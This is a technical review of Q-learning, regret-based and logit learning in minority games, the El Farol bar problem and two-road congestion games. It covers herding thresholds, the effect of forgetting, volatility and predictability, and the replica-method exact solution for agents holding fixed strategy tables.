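# Q-learning and regret-based learning in heterogeneous populations of agents competing for a scarce resource

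## Many agents and one limited resource

Q-learning and regret-based learning are two families of rules by which an agent improves its choices through trial and error. A Q-learner estimates the reward from each option and, after every round, corrects the estimate for the option it just tried. A regret-based learner tracks how much better each option would have done than the choices it actually made. Theorists understand both kinds of rule fairly well for a single agent in an unchanging environment. Both are harder to understand when many agents learn at once, especially if they compete for something that is worth having only while few others use it. Roads, bars and small markets are the usual examples, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) adds AI agents that compete for a shared, finite resource.

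Once enough agents learn that an option with limited capacity is good, so many choose it that it stops being good. Economists and physicists have studied this effect mainly in a few small games. They have solved some versions exactly for agents who follow the logit rule, which gives each option a score and makes the probability of choosing it rise exponentially with that score.

### The El Farol problem

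In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide independently each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursdays. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. The 100 people can't ask each other about their plans and know only the attendance in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people and stays home if they expect more.

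Suppose all 100 people use the same forecasting method. If it predicts 35, everybody goes and attendance is 100. If it predicts 76, nobody goes and attendance is zero. A shared forecast of 60 fails too, because 60 people would have to go and 40 stay home, although all 100 have the same reasons to go or stay. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a later summary, Arthur likens this to the Liar's Paradox, because a forecast that everyone believes causes the outcome that refutes it.

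So expectations have to differ, and the same attendance record can support different predictions. In Arthur's illustration, the last five attendances are 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone who expects next week to repeat last week predicts 35 and goes, while someone who expects the same attendance as five weeks earlier predicts 76 and stays at home. Both methods are defensible, and the record doesn't determine which is right, because that depends on the methods the other 99 people use.

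Arthur gave each simulated agent a random handful of such predictors and let it act on whichever had lately been most accurate. Mean attendance settled at 60. On average, about 40% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 and 60% forecast fewer, though individual predictors kept going in and out of use. Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* that the mean came out right because Arthur's pool of predictors was unbiased, and that with other pools it can be wrong. A correct mean can also hide a lot of waste, since a bar that alternates between 20 and 100 people also averages 60.

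### The minority game

In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned El Farol into a symmetric game, the minority game, in which the main object of study is the swings around the mean. N agents, usually an odd number, simultaneously choose between two options, labelled +1 and −1, and those on the less chosen side win. Let a_i be agent i's choice and A the sum of all the choices, so that A measures the imbalance between the two sides. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, by Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, analyses a version in which agent i receives −a_i A, so everyone in the majority loses |A| and everyone in the minority gains |A|. Challet and Zhang's original payoff depended only on the sign of A, but the collective behaviour is much the same and the linear payoff is easier to work with.

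If three of five agents choose +1 and two choose −1, then A = 3 − 2 = 1. The three receive −1 each and the two receive +1 each, so the group total is −1. If four choose +1 and one chooses −1, then A = 3. The four lose 3 points each and the other agent gains 3, so the group total is −9. In general, the payoffs add up to −A², and the group always loses something when N is odd.

In the 4–1 split, an agent in the majority gains by switching, because the split becomes 3–2 and the agent ends up on the smaller side, with +1 instead of −3. In the 3–2 split, an agent in the majority gains nothing by switching. The other side earns +1, but the move would make it the majority, so the agent would still get −1. An agent that expected +1 would be neglecting its own impact, the effect of its choice on the crowd it is trying to avoid. Algebraically, A includes a_i, so the payoff −a_i A equals −1 − a_i A₋ᵢ,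 where A₋ᵢ is the sum of the other agents' choices. The −1 is the agent's own impact, and it is the same whichever side the agent picks.

Replacing A by A − A₀, where A₀ represents the capacity, gives the El Farol problem. If +1 means going to the bar, then with 100 people and an attendance of n, A = 2n − 100, so a capacity of 60 corresponds to A₀ = 20. Each person who goes receives 2(60 − n), and each person who stays at home receives the opposite. Economists tend to prefer a version in which staying out has a fixed value. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, pay v to anyone who stays out and v + r(c − m) to anyone who enters, where c is the capacity, m the number of entrants and r a positive constant.

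All of these are congestion games, in which the cost of a resource rises with the number of its users. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies the textbook case of two roads with an infinitely large population, in which a share x of the drivers takes road 1. If the cost of road 1 is c₁x and that of road 2 is c₂(1 − x), the two are equal when x = c₂/(c₁ + c₂). With c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3, this share is 60%, the same figure as in the El Farol problem. Because the population is infinite, a single driver has no effect on the traffic, so own impact no longer matters.

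### Sorting or tossing coins

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, or probabilities of choosing, from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. In one equilibrium of the minority game, every agent chooses by tossing a fair coin. The choices of the other N − 1 agents then sum to zero on average, so both options have the same expected payoff and no agent can gain by choosing differently. A is a sum of N independent terms, each with variance 1, so the mean of A² is N and each agent loses one point per round on average.

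In the other main kind of equilibrium, the agents sort themselves. Half always use the resource and half never do, or, in the symmetric game, half always play +1 and half always play −1. If the number of agents is odd, one side has an extra member, so the imbalance is 1. In the 3–2 split above, for example, a member of the majority gains nothing by switching, and a member of the minority who switches drops from +1 to −3. A sorted population of 101 loses a total of one point a round, while a population of 101 coin-tossers loses an average of 101. No agent does worse than a coin-tosser does on average, since each member of the majority gets −1, which equals the coin-tosser's average, and each member of the minority gets +1.

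Sorting is difficult for the agents because there are so many ways to do it. Any (N − 1)/2 of them can form the smaller side, and that side can be either option, so the number of sorted equilibria is twice the number of ways to pick (N − 1)/2 agents out of N. Five agents have 20 sorted equilibria among 32 possible outcomes, while 101 agents have about 4 × 10²⁹, roughly one in six of all possible outcomes. The count grows almost as fast as 2ᴺ.

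Identical agents who reason identically have no way to settle on one of these equilibria. Marsili and colleagues observe that any two of them would sign a contract to toss one coin and take opposite sides, but the game allows no communication. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (Kets and Voorneveld, 2007) adds that a sorted outcome conflicts with a common assumption of game theory, that rational players in the same position will make the same choice. It also gives equal players unequal payoffs. Everyone in the majority would prefer an equilibrium that put them in the minority, but none of them can bring one about alone.

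Kets and Voorneveld also worked out the equilibria between full sorting and everyone tossing coins. With 2k + 1 players, k can choose each side while the last one plays any mixture, because that player is indifferent. In the other equilibria, fewer than k players choose each side and the rest, at least three of them, randomise with one common probability. For example, with five agents and linear payoffs, one agent can play −1 every time while the other four play +1 with probability two-thirds. Another equilibrium has one agent fixed on each side and three tossing coins, which gives a mean A² of 3, compared with 1 when the agents are sorted and 5 when they all toss coins.

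The two-road game also has many solutions, and they form a continuum. If the roads balance when 60% of drivers take road 1, the balance holds whether every driver takes it with probability 0.6 or half do so with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3. Equilibrium analysis alone does not determine which of these outcomes occurs. Modelling how drivers learn is one way to get an answer, but the answer depends on the learning rule. Kets and Voorneveld compared several well-known learning processes on the minority game and got considerably different predictions.

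### Volatility and predictability

Two quantities describe how well a population is doing. The first, volatility (σ²), is the mean of A² over many rounds. The agents together lose A² in each round, so volatility is also their average total loss per round. Researchers usually divide it by N, which gives 1 for coin-tossers and 1/N for a sorted population. Values above 1 mean that the agents do worse than if they ignored their experience. If all N agents choose the same side in every round, σ²/N reaches its maximum, N. Some papers use the variance of attendance instead of A. *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model*, by de Cara, Pla and Guinea, does this, and its coin-tossing value is 1/4 because A is twice the deviation of attendance from N/2.

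Predictability, H, concerns the part of the imbalance that an outsider could foresee. Without any public information it is the square of the average of A. If A is +11 in every round, H is 121, and a newcomer could earn money by always playing −1 (although the newcomer's own choice would shift A a little). If A jumps between +101 and −101 with equal frequency, H is zero although the waste is enormous. When the agents choose independently of one another, the two quantities obey a simple relation,

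σ² = H + Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ²),

where mᵢ is the average choice of agent i, running from −1 to +1. The sum is the noise that agents create by randomising. It equals N for coin-tossers and zero for agents who never change their minds.

Most versions of the game also contain a public signal, which takes one of P values in each round. It may be the record of recent winning sides, or something irrelevant to the game. Challet, in *Competition between adaptive agents*, uses the weather in Oxford as an example. If even one agent's choice depends on the weather, the outcome does too, and the others can exploit the pattern. H is then the squared mean imbalance for each signal, averaged over all the signals. If wet and dry days are equally common, and A averages +10 on wet days and −10 on dry ones, the overall mean is zero but H is 100.

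### How agents differ and what they observe

Agents in these games can differ in several ways, including in their strategy tables. A strategy table lists one choice, +1 or −1, for every value of the signal, so 8 possible signals allow 2⁸ = 256 tables. In the standard minority game, each agent holds a few tables, often two, which the modeller picks at random before play begins and never changes. Such differences are called fixed heterogeneity, or quenched disorder in physics. The ratio of possible signals to agents, α = P/N, then largely governs how the population behaves. Fixed tables do not make it easier to choose an equilibrium. *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game* reports that the number of Nash equilibria still grows exponentially with N and approaches 2ᴺ as α goes to zero.

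Agents may also start with different beliefs, modeled as different initial scores. They may learn at different speeds, with some reacting sharply to a small difference in score and others hardly at all. Marsili and colleagues allow for both in their logit model, and Bielawski and colleagues use a population of types that differ in these two ways. Agents may also follow different learning rules, as in *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation* (2025), where two subpopulations with different learning policies play the same minority game.

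Learning also depends on what the agents observe. With own-payoff feedback, an agent sees only what its chosen option paid. Duffy and Hopkins write this as a rule in which the score of entering changes only in rounds when the agent enters, so an agent that stays home learns nothing about how full the bar was. With foregone payoffs, the agent also learns what the other option would have paid, and updates both scores. A majority member in the 3–2 split may then credit the other option with +1, the payoff it saw there, or with −1, the payoff it would have received, since switching would have put that option in the majority. Marsili and colleagues call agents who use the first estimate naive and those who use the second sophisticated. Duffy and Hopkins use the second, adding the agent itself to the crowd whenever it stayed out.

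In the linear minority game, an agent that knows the rules can use its own payoff to infer the payoff of the action it did not take. Its payoff is −a_i A and it knows a_i, so it can work out A and then the other payoff. The distinction between own-payoff and full feedback matters when the agent does not know the payoff formula, or when one option gives a fixed payoff whatever the others do.

The table sets out the logit rule and the two families of rules that depart from it.

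| Rule | What the agent stores | What it updates after a round | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit learning | A score for each option or strategy table | Every score, including those of options it did not choose, by adding the payoff | Probability proportional to the exponential of Γ times the score |
| Q-learning | An estimated value for each option, often separately for each state | Only the value of the option it chose, moved part of the way towards the new payoff | Softmax, or mostly the best option with occasional random choices |
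| Regret-based learning | The average amount by which each option would have beaten its actual earnings | The regret for every option | Probability proportional to the regret, counting only positive regrets |

The "state" in the Q-learning row is whatever the agent conditions on. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes an El Farol model whose state is last week's attendance. With 100 people, there are 101 states and two actions, so each agent keeps 202 values. The regret row follows a procedure from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Suppose an agent has earned an average of −1 per round, but would have earned −0.4 by always going and −0.8 by always staying at home. Its regrets are 0.6 for going and 0.2 for staying at home, so it goes with probability 0.6/0.8 = 3/4.

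Neither Q-learning nor regret-based learning depends on the kind of feedback it is usually given. Regret, for example, can be estimated without observing foregone payoffs, and Hart and Mas-Colell describe a variant of their main procedure for players who see only their own payoffs. To estimate what it would have earned by playing option B whenever it played option A, such a player takes its payoffs from the rounds in which it played B and multiplies each by the ratio of the probability of playing A to that of playing B in that round.

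## Logit learning and the speed at which it starts to herd

Logit learners add each option's payoff to its score U, whether or not they chose it, and pick each option with probability proportional to exp(ΓU), so only the differences between scores matter. If one of two options leads by 0.5, the agent picks it 73% of the time when Γ = 2 and 99% of the time when Γ = 10.

### Three versions of the rule

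The literature uses "logit learning" for three rules that weight past payoffs differently. In the first, scores accumulate forever, so a small lasting advantage eventually decides the choice. If one option's payoff is 0.01 higher every round, its score leads by 10 after 1,000 rounds. Adding a payoff to an option's score multiplies its probability by the exponential of Γ times that payoff, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This rule is therefore the same as multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm in computer science.

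In the second version, the score is the average payoff so far. The lead in the example stays at 0.01 however long the agent plays, so with Γ = 10 the agent picks the better option only 52.5% of the time. Economists call this smooth fictitious play, because an option's average past payoff is what it would earn against opponents who kept repeating their past behaviour.

The third version is a logit reply to the last round only, with the latest payoff as the whole score. A single formula covers this version and the first:

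U(t+1) = (1 − λ)U(t) + newest payoff.

With λ = 0 every past round keeps its full weight, and with λ = 1 only the last round counts. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula of this kind to study drivers who choose between two roads.

### One score for the whole population

Marsili and Challet, in *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets*, worked out the simplest case, a minority game without public signals in which all agents start with equal scores. Dividing payoffs by N keeps them between −1 and +1, so the payoff is −A/N for option +1 and A/N for option −1. U now stands for half the difference between the two scores, which falls by A/N in each round. Every agent sees the same A and ignores its own impact, so a single value of U always describes the whole population.

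Each agent chooses +1 with probability (1 + tanh(ΓU))/2. The function tanh rises from −1 to +1 and is almost equal to its argument near zero. The average choice is then tanh(ΓU), and in a large population A/N is close to this average, which gives

U(t+1) = U(t) − tanh(ΓU(t)).

At U = 0 everyone chooses either option with probability 1/2, and the score stays where it is. Near this point tanh(ΓU) ≈ ΓU, which gives U(t+1) ≈ (1 − Γ)U(t). A small disturbance shrinks only if 1 − Γ lies between −1 and +1, so U = 0 is stable only for Γ below 2. Below Γ = 1 the score decays to zero without changing sign. Between 1 and 2 it changes sign every round as it shrinks toward zero.

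Starting from U = 0.1 with Γ = 1, the next value is 0.1 − tanh(0.1) = 0.0003, so the disturbance is almost gone after one round. With Γ = 3, the score goes from 0.1 to −0.19, 0.33, −0.43 and 0.43, then keeps alternating between about +0.43 and −0.43. The amplitude U of this cycle satisfies 2U = tanh(ΓU). At U = 0.43, tanh(3 × 0.43) is about 0.86, so 93% of the agents choose +1 in one round and 93% choose −1 in the next.

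Slightly above the threshold the cycle is small, and at Γ = 2.1 the larger side holds about 69% of the agents. In the limit of infinite Γ, agents always pick the option with the higher score, and the whole population switches sides every round, as in Arthur's bar problem when everyone uses the same forecast.

### Why the losses grow with the square of N

Coin-tossers' choices mostly cancel, so σ² stays at about N. In the cycle, the agents all lean the same way at once, so A is a fixed fraction of N and σ² is a fixed fraction of N². Mosetti, Challet and Zhang, in *Minority Games with heterogeneous timescales*, give the volatility as 4U²N², which is 0.74N² at Γ = 3. With 101 agents, each loses about 75 points a round on average in the units of the original game, where a coin-tosser loses one. Doubling the population doubles the loss per agent. Predictability H is still zero, although anyone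 who knew last round's winner could predict the next one.

Suppose 101 agents with equal scores toss coins and 56 choose +1, so A = 11. All 101 learn that +1 was crowded. With Γ = 1, they then favour −1 enough to produce an expected imbalance of −11. With Γ = 3, the expected imbalance is −32, and about 66 agents choose −1. They then learn that −1 was crowded, and about 78 choose +1. Each agent's response would make sense if the others repeated their choices, but they all respond to the same information, so with Γ = 3 they overcorrect and the imbalance grows at both steps.

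Overreaction increases fluctuations even in the stable range. *Dynamical instabilities in a simple minority game with discounting* (Challet, De Martino and Marsili, 2008) calculates how random choices make the score fluctuate around zero. For large populations without forgetting, its formula implies σ²/N = 2/(2 − Γ). This ratio is about 1 for very slow learners, as it is for agents who toss coins. At Γ = 1 it is 2, because the agents respond to each chance imbalance with an equal and opposite one, and their random choices add a new chance imbalance. At Γ = 1.8 it is 10.

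The threshold is 2 only because the payoffs were divided by N. With the original payoff −a_i A, it is 2/N, or about 0.02 for 101 agents. A learning speed that avoids herding in a small group can therefore cause it in a larger one. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) proves a corresponding result for two roads and multiplicative weights. However small the fixed learning rate, enough traffic destabilises the equilibrium, and if the roads are identical, almost all drivers end up alternating between them together. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the threshold rises if agents start with different scores.

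### What forgetting changes

With forgetting, the equation becomes U(t+1) = (1 − λ)U(t) − tanh(ΓU(t)). Near zero, each round multiplies the score by about 1 − λ − Γ, so the resting point U = 0 is stable only if Γ < 2 − λ. The threshold is 2 for agents who forget nothing (λ = 0) and 1 for agents who respond only to the last round (λ = 1).

A shorter memory makes a population less stable because the old score partly offsets the reaction to the latest round. With Γ = 1.8 and U = 0.1, the reaction is about −0.18 and the new score is −0.08. If the agents first forget 30% of the old score, the same reaction takes the score to −0.11, which is further from zero than the original 0.1.

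Some forgetting reduces volatility when agents learn slowly. Mosetti and colleagues found in simulations that volatility is lowest when λ + Γ is about 1. With Γ = 0.5, the formula of Challet and colleagues gives σ²/N = 1.33 without forgetting, 1.25 at λ = 0.5 and 1.33 again at λ = 1.

Authors write forgetting in two ways, which makes their thresholds hard to compare. The equation above adds the newest payoff at full weight. The alternative is a weighted average in which the newest payoff has weight λ, and Mosetti and colleagues show that the condition is then λ(Γ + 1) < 2. With λ = 0.1, the threshold for Γ is 1.9 in the first form and 19 in the second. The behaviour is the same, because the scores in the second form are ten times smaller. The second form also explains why smooth fictitious play eventually settles down. The newest payoff has weight 1/t in round t, so the condition holds once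 t exceeds (Γ + 1)/2. With Γ = 99, that happens after round 50.

If the capacity is not half the population, crossing the threshold can lead to behaviour more complex than a two-round cycle. Suppose two roads balance when 60% of drivers take the first, which gives the same equation as a large El Farol bar with room for 60%. Without forgetting, the balance is stable up to Γ ≈ 2.08, and at high enough Γ the traffic becomes chaotic, never settling into a repeating pattern. Bielawski and colleagues (2023) prove that with λ = 0.5 and a high Γ, the traffic still settles into a two-round cycle for any balance point between one third and two thirds. Forgetting therefore makes the instability start at a lower Γ but keeps it simpler. It also moves the resting point towards an even split, so that with λ = 0.5 and Γ = 1, about 57% of drivers take the first road rather than 60%.

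Challet and colleagues also studied agents who can stay out. Buyers and sellers decide whether to trade, and trading pays, minus a fixed cost, if the other side is more numerous. With λ = 0.35 and a cost of 0.05, their condition makes the resting point unstable for Γ between about 1.8 and 11. Above that range it is stable again because hardly anyone trades (about 3% at Γ = 12). The large oscillation is still possible there, and random noise can start or stop it after an extremely long time. A long calm stretch in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the population will stay calm.

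### Rules in which only the losers move

Logit learners with a common score never beat coin-tossers in this game, because they all choose +1 with the same probability and so never sort themselves into opposing groups. Agents can separate if each bases its next choice on its last one. Reents, Metzler and Kinzel, in *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game*, analysed one such rule, in which winners repeat their choice and each loser switches with probability p.

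If p = 2x/N, about x agents switch per round, and in a large population σ² = 1 + 4x + 4x²/3. With one switch per round, σ² is about 6.3 for a thousand agents or a million, while for agents who choose by coin toss it equals N. Herding returns if p stays fixed as N grows. At p = 0.4, the majority changes sides every round, and the loss per agent is about 7 with 101 agents and more than 60 with 1,001. Challet concludes that efficiency depends mainly on how many agents switch per round, under both this rule and logit learning.

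The agents need to know only whether they won and roughly how many players there are, since N determines a suitable p. The rule is slow because few agents move at a time. Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011), in *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, estimated that it needs about √N rounds and proposed a faster rule. Let N = 2M + 1, with M + Δ + 1 agents on the crowded side and M − Δ on the other. If each loser switches with probability close to Δ/M, about Δ agents move, which is the number needed. Chance leaves an error of about √Δ. With a million agents, a typical first excess of 500 falls to about 22, then 5, then 2. The number of rounds grows only as log log N.

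Agents can reach this speed only if they know the size of the excess, whereas in the standard minority game they learn only which side won. Dhar and colleagues also adjusted the switching probability so that a loser expects to win equally often by staying or moving, and so has no reason to deviate. No probability has this property when the split reaches M against M + 1. If nobody moves, the same M agents win forever. They suggest that everyone should then switch with a small probability, which spreads the wins but occasionally produces a larger imbalance.

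Biswas, Ghosh and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous transition of social efficiencies in the stochastic strategy minority game*, asked how accurately the agents must know the excess. If all agents believe it to be g times its true size, the population still reaches the narrowest split when g is below 2. Above 2 the population keeps oscillating, and at g = 2.5 the crowded side holds about 60% of the agents. The threshold has the same cause as the one for Γ. If more than twice the excess moves, the new majority is larger than the old one. When guesses vary at random from agent to agent and round to round, only the average guess has to stay below twice the true value. When each agent's guess is permanently too high by its own amount, those who overestimate most earn least, because they switch and land in the majority more often.

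Biswas and colleagues also describe a version in which agents don't observe the excess and instead act as if it started near √M and shrank steadily on a preset schedule. The true excess falls to about half the scheduled value and then shrinks with it, reaching order one in a time proportional to log N. If the schedule falls too fast, too few agents move before it ends, and the population gets stuck with a majority on one side.

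## The exact solution for logit learners with fixed strategy tables

The game without signals reduces to a single score for the whole population, but the standard minority game does not. Its agents hold different strategy tables, so the same outcome can raise the score of one agent's table and lower that of another's. Describing 1,000 agents with two tables each therefore takes 1,000 linked equations. Marsili and colleagues solved the game by showing that logit learning lowers the predictability H, and then calculating the lowest value that H can reach.

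### Signals and tables

Each agent holds S tables, which the modeller fills in by tossing coins. In every round, one of the P signals comes up at random, and the agent picks a table by the logit rule and makes the choice it prescribes for that signal. Afterwards it updates the scores of all its tables:

U_s(t+1) = U_s(t) − a_s A/P,

where a_s is the choice that table s prescribed in that round. A table gains if it prescribed the less chosen side. Dividing by P instead of N only rescales the scores.

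Suppose there are four signals, and an agent's two tables prescribe (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (+1, −1, −1, +1). The tables agree at signals 1 and 3, so the agent has no choice there. They differ at signals 2 and 4, and switching tables changes its action at both. An agent that switches to correct a mistake at signal 2 may therefore make one at signal 4.

Two random tables agree on half of the signals, on average. For S = 2, the average imbalance at a given signal is

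⟨A⟩ = Ω + Σᵢ ξᵢ mᵢ.

Ω is the sum of the choices of all agents whose tables agree at that signal. For these agents ξᵢ is zero, and for each of the others it is the choice in the agent's first table. mᵢ now describes how agent i uses its tables, from −1 (always the second) to +1 (always the first). H is the average of ⟨A⟩² over all signals.

Chakraborti and colleagues credit Savit, Manuca and Riolo with discovering that σ²/N and H/N depend on P and N only through the ratio α = P/N. Simulations with 32, 64 and 128 signals fall on the same curves when plotted against α, apart from small deviations due to the finite number of agents.

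### Why learning lowers H

A single round changes the scores very little. A is typically about √N, so a score moves by about √N/P, which shrinks as the game grows. One round also tests a table on only one of the P signals. Scores therefore change substantially only over about P rounds. Marsili and colleagues measure time in units of P rounds, τ = t/P, and average the payoffs over a short slice of this time. The slice is so short that the choice probabilities hardly change, but in a large game it still contains many rounds. The random signals and the random choices of the other agents then average out, which leaves

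dU_s/dτ = v_s, where v_s is the average of −a_s⟨A⟩ over the signals.

In other words, each score grows at a rate equal to the table's average payoff.

The logit rule turns this into an equation for π_s, the probability that the agent uses table s:

dπ_s/dτ = Γ π_s (v_s − v̄).

Here v̄ is the average payoff of the agent's tables, weighted by how often it uses them. If an agent with Γ = 1 uses two tables equally often, and their payoffs are 0.2 and 0, then v̄ = 0.1 and the probability of using the better table grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per unit of τ.

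The next step is to see how H depends on π_s. Using table s a little more often adds a little of a_s to the average imbalance at every signal. The slope of H with respect to π_s is therefore twice the average of a_s⟨A⟩, which is −2v_s. A table pays well if it tends to prescribe the side opposite the predictable majority, so using it more reduces that majority. Combining the two results and adding up over all agents and tables gives

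dH/dτ = −2 Σᵢ Γᵢ Σ_s π_s (v_s − v̄)².

No term on the right can be positive, so H never rises. It stops falling only when every agent gets the same average payoff from all the tables it still uses. This holds for any set of tables and for agents with different values of Γ, because Γᵢ affects only how fast agent i's learning lowers H. H is also convex, because it is a sum of squares of linear expressions, so agents can't get stuck in a local minimum above the global one, although more than one point may reach that global minimum.

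The averaging step left out some noise that persists however large the population is. Payoffs are about √N in size, and averaging over about P rounds reduces their randomness by a factor of √P, which leaves noise of order √(N/P). Marsili and Challet's *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game* adds this noise to the equations. With this noise included, H, calculated from the current choice probabilities, falls steadily only when Γ is close to zero. At larger Γ the probabilities keep fluctuating.

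The frequencies with which agents use their tables in the long run still minimise H. The scores of the tables an agent keeps using must grow at the same average rate, because otherwise one would pull ahead and the agent would abandon the others. The scores of abandoned tables must grow no faster than this. These are exactly the conditions for a minimum of H when probabilities can't be negative and must add up to one. Marsili and Challet also found that the collective noise increases with Γ, so Γ behaves like a temperature for the population, although it is an inverse temperature for a single agent.

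*Minority Games* (2008) gives the characteristic time for reaching this state as about N/Γ rounds. Chakraborti and colleagues advise waiting 2000P/Γ rounds before measuring anything, which is two million rounds for 100 signals and Γ = 0.1. They complain that many published simulations do not account for this.

### Finding the minimum with replicas

The review *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* describes the approach as finding a function that the learning minimises, then calculating its minimum by the replica method. Physicists developed this method for disordered materials such as spin glasses, in which the interactions between atoms are random but fixed, like the agents' strategy tables.

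The calculation treats H as an energy. Let Z be the sum of exp(−βH) over all possible combinations of the agents' table-use probabilities. When β is very large, the combinations with the lowest H dominate the sum, so −(log Z)/β approaches the minimum of H. This minimum depends on the tables, so finding its typical value requires averaging log Z over all the ways of filling them in.

Averages of logarithms are hard to calculate, but log Z is the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to zero. If n is a whole number, Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the game, which have identical tables but separate probabilities for the agents in each copy. Averaging over the tables is easy because the entries are independent coin tosses. The result depends only on how similar the copies are to one another. For large N, a single degree of similarity dominates, and the last step extends the resulting formula from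 whole numbers to n = 0.

That extension isn't rigorous. The calculation also assumes that every pair of copies is equally similar, which is correct here because H has only one valley. In a large population, almost every way of filling in the tables gives the same H/N, so the average also describes individual games.

### The solution for two tables

The result for S = 2 comes down to a problem for one agent. Each agent has a number z, drawn from the standard normal distribution, which measures how much the draw of tables favours its first table over its second. The agent's average table use is m = z/ζ if z lies between −ζ and ζ. If z is outside this range, m is +1 or −1 and the agent always uses the same table. The threshold ζ is the same for everyone and follows from α:

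α = (1 + Q0)ζ²

Q0 = 1 − √(2/π) exp(−ζ²/2)/ζ − (1 − 1/ζ²) erf(ζ/√2).

Q0 is the average of m² over the agents, and erf(ζ/√2) is the probability that a standard normal number lies between −ζ and ζ. Chakraborti and colleagues print exp(−ζ²) in the formula for Q0, but this is a misprint, since averaging m² over their own distribution of m gives exp(−ζ²/2). The other quantities are

χ = erf(ζ/√2) / (α − erf(ζ/√2))

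H/N = (1 + Q0) / (2(1 + χ)²)

σ²/N = H/N + (1 − Q0)/2.

χ measures how strongly the agents' average choices respond to a small lasting push. The last formula is the earlier relation between volatility and predictability, with a factor of 1/2 because an agent's tables differ on only half of the signals.

The case α = 1 can be solved by iteration, starting from ζ = 0.5. Each step calculates Q0 from ζ, then replaces ζ by √(α/(1 + Q0)). The values converge to ζ ≈ 0.789 and Q0 ≈ 0.605. Then erf(ζ/√2) ≈ 0.57, so 43% of the agents always use the same table and χ ≈ 0.57/0.43 ≈ 1.33. This gives H/N ≈ 1.605/(2 × 2.33²) ≈ 0.15 and σ²/N ≈ 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, so these agents lose about a third as much as agents who choose by coin toss.

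| α | ζ | Agents who always use one table | Q0 | H/N | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.77 | 8% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.789 | 43% | 0.605 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.337 | 0.436 | 66% | 0.775 | 0 | 0.11 |

With 1,000 signals, the three rows correspond to 250, 1,000 and about 2,960 agents. At first, adding agents helps everyone because the newcomers reduce the predictable imbalances by exploiting them.

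### Frozen agents and the critical value

Agents who always use the same table are called frozen. One of their tables keeps outperforming the other, so the difference between their scores grows in proportion to time, and the probability of using the weaker table goes to zero. For the other agents, often called fickle, the difference stays finite and they keep switching between tables.

At α_c ≈ 0.337, χ becomes infinite and H reaches zero. Below this value, nobody can predict the less chosen side from the signal. H is zero only if the average imbalance is zero at each of the P signals, which gives P linear equations for the N numbers mᵢ. Frozen agents can't help satisfy them because their mᵢ is fixed at +1 or −1, so there must be at least as many fickle agents as signals. The transition happens when the two numbers are equal, so the share of fickle agents there is P/N. In the table above,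 34% of the agents are fickle at α = 0.337. If each agent's two tables are exact opposites, nobody is frozen at the transition and α_c is 1.

The same reasoning explains why, as Challet reports, naive agents, who ignore their own impact, reach the transition at the same α_c whether the payoff is linear in A or depends only on its sign.

The transition comes at a larger α when agents have more tables. Marsili and colleagues found numerically that α_c(S) ≈ 0.337 + (S − 2)/2, which they suspect may be exact. At α = 0.5, a population is above its critical value with two tables per agent but below it with three (α_c ≈ 0.84). While H is positive, an agent would gain from an extra table because it could better exploit the predictable imbalances. But if every agent gets extra tables, the population crosses the transition, and from there volatility rises towards the coin-tossing value. Marsili and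 colleagues compare this with the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals overuse a shared resource and all end up worse off.

In populations of realistic size, the exact solution becomes inaccurate slightly above α_c. As H shrinks, the useful signal in the payoffs becomes weak compared with the noise, which all agents share. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, volatility departs from the exact solution when H/σ² falls to about 0.39/√P, which is about 4% for P = 100 signals.

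### Own impact

Above α_c, naive learners settle down but don't reach a Nash equilibrium, because of their own impact on A. An agent's own choice is part of A, which lowers its payoff by one point in every round. The agent's records include this loss only for the table it used. To score the unused table, the agent multiplies that table's prescription by an A that contains the choice it actually made, and over many signals this contribution averages out to nearly zero. Using a table with probability π therefore lowers that table's recorded payoff per round by π.

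Suppose one table is really better by half a point per round, and the agent uses it with probability π. The agent settles where the two recorded payoffs are equal, so 0.5 − π = −(1 − π) and π = 0.75. It uses the worse table in a quarter of the rounds and so loses an average of an eighth of a point per round. It freezes on the better table only if the real difference is more than one point.

Marsili and colleagues let agents correct for this by adding a bonus η to the payoff of the table they used. The penalty for using a table then shrinks from π to (1 − η)π. With η = 0.5, the agent in the example always uses its better table. Repeating the derivation with the bonus shows that learning now minimises

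H_η = H − η Σᵢ Σ_s π_s².

When η = 1, this equals σ² − N, apart from terms negligible in large populations. Agents who fully account for their own impact therefore minimise volatility instead of predictability, although each one cares only about its own payoff. Volatility is linear in each agent's probabilities, so its minima lie where every agent uses a single table. These states are Nash equilibria of the game in which agents can use only the tables they hold. The starting scores determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

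Such agents only need to add one point per round to the payoff of the table they used, without knowing what payoff the unused table would really have given. At α = 1, Marsili and colleagues' approximate calculation gives a volatility of at least 0.19N in these equilibria, compared with 0.35N for naive agents. In their simulations, volatility is close to this bound when S is small.

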